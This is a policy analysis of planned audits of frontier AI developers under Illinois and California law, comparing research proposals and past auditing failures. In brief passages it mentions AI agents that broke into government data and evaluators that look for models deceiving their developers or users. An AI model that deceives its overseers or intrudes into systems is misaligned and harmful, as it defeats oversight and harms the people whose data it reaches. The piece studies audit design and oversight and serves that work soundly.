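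Most of these bills will have to be reintroduced, because bills this Congress has not passed lapse in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump will still be able to veto legislation. In previewing a December conference, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed who would license and pay the auditors among the questions for the new Congress.

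A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit without overriding the state's law. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if state officials find that it requires audits at least as strict. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary.

### Who could do the audits?

Few organisations have everything Illinois requires of an auditor. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. It suggests firms that audit cybersecurity or algorithms could learn what they lack by 2028.

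Outside groups that assess frontier AI today mostly test the models rather than audit the companies. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for models that deceive their developers or users. Governments also test models, through CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain.

METR is funded mainly by donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It therefore has no fees to lose, but it still needs developers' cooperation to do its work. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, because the company had shared sensitive information. The two government institutes are publicly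 funded, but they too have relied largely on voluntary agreements for early access. Trump's executive order of 2 June keeps that access voluntary, MeriTalk reports. Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and compulsory licensing is ruled out.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard meant to set minimum terms for the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations. Auditors could cite it as best practice in Illinois, or as an industry standard in California, where registered auditors must follow suitable industry standards if they exist. That might help an auditor resist a developer that offered too little access. But AEF-1 covers the conditions for evaluating AI systems, so an auditor would still need another standard to decide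 whether a company's controls were good enough.

### The state rules compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit required? | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may do covered audits |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants a designated organisation | The client, among registered auditors |
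| Who pays? | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer, at market rates; the fee can't depend on the result | Usually the client; reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict |
| What does the auditor examine? | Compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, and internal controls | Risks from an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law |
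| Who sees the full report? | The developer; the public and officials get a redacted copy | No rule on individual audits | The client; the agency may obtain information when it investigates a complaint |
| Who disciplines the auditor? | Nobody under the Act | The Government Operations Agency, by ending the designation | The same agency, by removal from the register; the accountancy board for accountants |

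## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI audits?

Illinois will let the largest AI developers choose and pay their own auditors from 2028, an arrangement that has worked poorly in building control and food safety. But auditing an AI developer differs from surveying a ship or inspecting a packing shed, and some of the differences could make those problems easier to solve. Researchers who have proposed AI audit systems disagree about how much to rely on private auditors.

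### Public bodies, private auditors or licensed competitors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. It ranks each by how severe and uncertain its risks were, how much it cost to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence was. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these rankings were high, as in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity, while private parties did most of it for radio devices and company accounts. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would check a developer's governance, much of its security and its scores on standard tests.

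The ranking shows where governments have chosen to do the work themselves, which may not be where public inspection works best. Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes was effective, but assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit its risks. Their plan also needs a lot of people. They estimated 100 to 2,000 employees, figures they call rough, by scaling the staff of three closely supervised industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

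*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying mainly on independent private auditors. It describes four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor depends heavily on what the developer provides, to the highest, which nobody can yet achieve, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. The proposal would limit how much income an auditor may earn from one client, make people wait before moving between auditor and developer, and standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for easy terms. A separate body would oversee the auditors, like the one that has supervised company auditors in the United States since the Enron scandal.

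In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble elsewhere. But they don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, the question that matters most in the older cases, because few studies have tested the alternatives. They wanted to see progress on this question by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have an interest in how much of it goes to private bodies.

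*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market for regulation. The government would set the results it wanted and license several private regulators able to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, but could switch. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), states that the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they achieve public goals, because all of them would have to meet those goals to keep their licences. In one example, an expert group licenses firms that test models by trying to make them help with biological weapons. A firm gets a licence only if its tests justify high confidence that a model it clears would not give terrorists significant help.

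Licensing private regulators works only if the government can tell when one is failing. It can count crashes among self-driving cars, but not the biological attacks that a regulator prevented. A regulator could therefore win clients by being lenient and still keep its licence for years. Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, acknowledge that regulators might collude with their clients, that there may be too few developers to sustain competition, and that governments may neglect oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. The Boeing case also complicates Stein and colleagues' argument, since aviation was among the regimes in which public bodies were most involved.

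*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Connecticut that resembles this model on a small scale. The state sets risk standards and can select up to five organisations to check AI systems against them, but no company has to use these organisations.

The general arguments for private auditors concern pay, skill and speed. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to recruit top engineers and give them little reason to invent new testing tools, whereas a market would attract investors who could back several approaches at once. Speed matters because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so an annual audit could soon be out of date.

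The staffing figures give less support to the argument about skill. Brundage and colleagues put Britain's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff, METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Auditing firms in a fast-growing private market could also hire away the government's experts, as private building control firms hired away English councils' staff, and leave nobody in government able to judge the auditors' work.

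### How closely does AI resemble the older cases?

| Condition | Nearest older case | How frontier AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Client choice and payment | Building control in England | Much the same |
| Number of clients | Classification societies, with hundreds of shipowners | Mostly worse |
| Settled standards | New Zealand's building code | Worse |
| A second inspector | Port state control | Worse now, but easier to arrange |
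| Visible outcomes | Food outbreaks and ship losses | Better for small failures, no better for disasters |
| Access and secrecy | The peanut company's hidden test results | Worse |
| Staff moving between auditor and client | The melon auditor who had been the farm's consultant | Worse |
| Power to stop the activity | American food audits | Similar to food, much weaker than shipping |

Developers already choose and pay outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside, with access like an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house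 AI safety evaluation*. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly on factories assigned to them than on factories that had hired them. AI auditors have the same incentive to keep a client, although testing a model is very different from measuring dust from factory chimneys.

Kalkar and colleagues propose making developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would select, assign and pay the auditors. They argue mainly from the failure of credit ratings and don't measure the effect of letting clients choose their auditors. One of their models, the American overseer of company auditors, is only a partial precedent, because it collects compulsory fees for its own work but companies still choose and pay the auditors it supervises. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer, because it can appoint a reviewer itself and make the firm pay.

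The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to avoid depending on one client. Auditors in other fields often hold that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of their income. In their calculations, Stein and colleagues assumed six developers, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. If fees followed market share, an auditor that worked for all six would still get 25 per cent of its AI income from each of the largest two. To get below 15 per cent, it would need other work worth two-thirds as much as all its AI audits. An auditor with only one client would need to earn almost six times that client's fee elsewhere. A firm the size of Accenture can easily meet such a limit, but the unit that does the audits, and the bonuses of the people who run it, may still depend on one developer.

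The small number of developers also has advantages. A government could recheck every audit instead of a sample, and outsiders would notice if a developer changed its auditor. As long as qualified auditors are scarce, a developer may struggle to replace a strict one.

Standards are a bigger problem for AI than they were for New Zealand's building inspectors, who worked from a public code. Under the Illinois law, AI developers write most of the standard they are audited against. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, tech industry groups opposed the law because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. The centre replied that the audit was modest, since it only checked whether developers kept their own commitments, and that everyone had until 2028 to prepare.

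Governments can write more exact standards. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. An auditor can easily check those figures, but they don't measure dangers that the questions don't cover. The melon farm's checklist had a similar gap.

AI has no equivalent of the port officers who reinspect ships and aren't chosen by the shipowner. Yet models should be easier to recheck than ships. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second auditor could repeat a test months later on the same version with the same settings. The first auditor couldn't blame a different result on changed conditions, as food auditors do. The public can also test a released model, but can't see how well a developer guards its unreleased models or how its staff use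 them. Repeating a test is also useless if the developer has since trained the model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to do this, and suggest that auditors plant markers in their tests to detect it.

Smaller AI failures are discovered sooner than leaks inside a wall. Kalkar and colleagues cite several from 2026, including AI agents that broke into government data. Such incidents could show within months which auditors overlook weak controls. They would be much weaker evidence of how well an auditor judges the risk that a model helps someone kill thousands of people. Auditing for that risk resembles inspecting tall buildings for fire safety.

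Port officers can board a ship and ask to see a lifeboat lowered, but AI auditors depend on the developer for most of what they examine. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted outside evaluators' access and given them very little time. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may soften its criticism to keep its access to future models. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model fails could help an attacker.

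Developers keep extensive records. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, lists test results, monitoring logs and incident records among the evidence they already produce. An auditor could learn more from these than from a building site's paperwork, provided the developer hands them over. The peanut company also had useful records, but its auditor did not see them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting auditors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not earn a pass by withholding it. Another partial remedy is for an independent reviewer to read redacted documents in full. METR has done this in at least one case, which allowed it to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

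The few people qualified to audit frontier AI often know one another. Kalkar and colleagues warn that many evaluators share friends, colleagues and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in developers, which are hard to sell quickly because they aren't publicly traded. They would bar lead auditors from owning such shares, but let developers' recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit. METR refuses payment, but critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Hadfield and Clark see a benefit in people moving from developers to auditors, since engineers who have built a system may know best how it can fail. Long waiting periods before such moves would therefore deprive AI auditing of more expertise than building inspection, where inspectors have far more employers to choose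 from.

A port can detain a ship, and federal inspectors can close a meat plant by withdrawing, but an Illinois developer that fails its audit can still release its next model. A failed food audit at least threatens the supplier's sales, but *Closing the AI Trust Gap* concedes that AI certification may change little if buyers don't care about it. If a government did have the power to stop a model, the developer could easily switch it off on its own computers without evacuating anyone, but it couldn't recall copies that others had already downloaded.

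### A critical report, then a second year

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will not use a new model internally until it has tested whether the model could help make biological weapons. In 2028 the auditor finds that staff used two models before the tests were complete, and reports that the developer did not substantially comply. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report, and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The developer must then arrange its 2029 audit.

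The auditor took a considerable risk by writing that report. Suppose it charges $4 million a year and had hoped to keep the client for five more years, putting $20 million at stake. If the criticism raised its chance of being replaced by 30 percentage points, honesty cost it $6 million on average. If a false pass had only a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, honesty would have been more profitable only if exposure cost the auditor over $300 million, which is more than a small specialist organisation is worth. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a critical report would depend heavily on the auditor's conscience, or on its hope of being known for strictness.

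If an auditor finds a problem, the developer can fix it and keep the auditor. It has some reason to, because dismissing a critical auditor would attract attention, particularly if the developer had publicly supported the audit law, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. The developer can also hire a different auditor, either to get an easier report or because the first one was slow or misunderstood the tests.

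A company may find it easier to pass an audit by weakening its own commitments. If its revised framework promises to test models before internal use "where practicable", even a strict auditor may have to find that the company complied, even if it skipped the tests. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that some developers' frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

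A new auditor could argue that it needs last year's full report and is therefore entitled to see it. European law is firmer about ships. When a ship changes classification society, the old society must hand over the ship's survey history. American listed companies must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. In Illinois, the attorney general may see only the redacted report, which might not show whether the new auditor re-examined the early use of models. Even the higher penalty for a second violation would be small for the developer.

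The 2029 report will probably be favourable, whether because the developer improved, it weakened its promise, or the new auditor was lenient. Anyone can check for a weaker promise by comparing the two published frameworks. Somebody independent would have to examine the records the new auditor saw to tell whether the developer improved or the auditor was lenient.

### What to expect by 2030

The older cases support several predictions about AI audits. The percentages are judgements, and a change in federal law could overturn some of them.

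Developers will choose their own auditors for the first round of Illinois audits (90 per cent confidence). Anthropic supports pooled funding in principle but is paying its first embedded evaluator itself, and English ministers have not committed to stopping clients from choosing their own building inspectors. A law assigning auditors to developers before 2028 would be the clearest sign that this prediction was wrong.

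There is an 80 per cent chance that at least nine in ten of the Illinois audits published by the end of 2030 will find substantial compliance. The melon farm's auditing firm passed nearly all its clients, and AI developers will also have the advantage of writing their own standards. Readers can check this forecast against the main conclusion of each published report.

If auditors report that developers broke specific commitments, at least one of those developers will probably weaken or drop the commitment it broke within a year (a 70 per cent chance). Food suppliers could choose among audit checklists of varying strictness, and AI developers can rewrite the commitments they are audited against. A sign of weakening would be a "may" that replaces a number, a deadline or a "will" from the previous year's framework.

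Developers will probably change auditors more often after critical reports than after favourable ones (65 per cent likely). Emissions-testing garages in competitive areas similarly lost customers after failing their cars. The shortage of AI auditors makes this forecast less certain, and there will be so few audits that the pattern may be hard to confirm. If developers replaced their auditors after three of four critical reports and three of 14 favourable ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12. It would therefore help to also publish the reasons that developers and their former auditors give for each change.

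When a developer-paid auditor and a publicly funded body test the same version of a model for the same danger, the paid auditor will more often report the lower risk (65 per cent confidence). This prediction is based on evidence from Gujarat's factories and the supply-chain audits. The effect may be weaker in AI, because many evaluators entered the field out of concern about its dangers and public institutes also need developers' cooperation. To test the prediction, both bodies would have to record their methods before they start and publish comparable results.

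There is an 85 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, at least one developer with a favourable audit will have a serious incident caused by a weakness that existed when the auditor visited but was not mentioned in the report. The Erika, the peanut plant and the melon farm all had recent approvals, and AI agents caused several serious incidents in 2026. After each incident, investigators could check the developer's last audit to see whether the fault was within the auditor's remit and visible at the time, as port officers do with classification societies. To judge whether the audits were useful, they would also need to know how often incidents followed critical reports.
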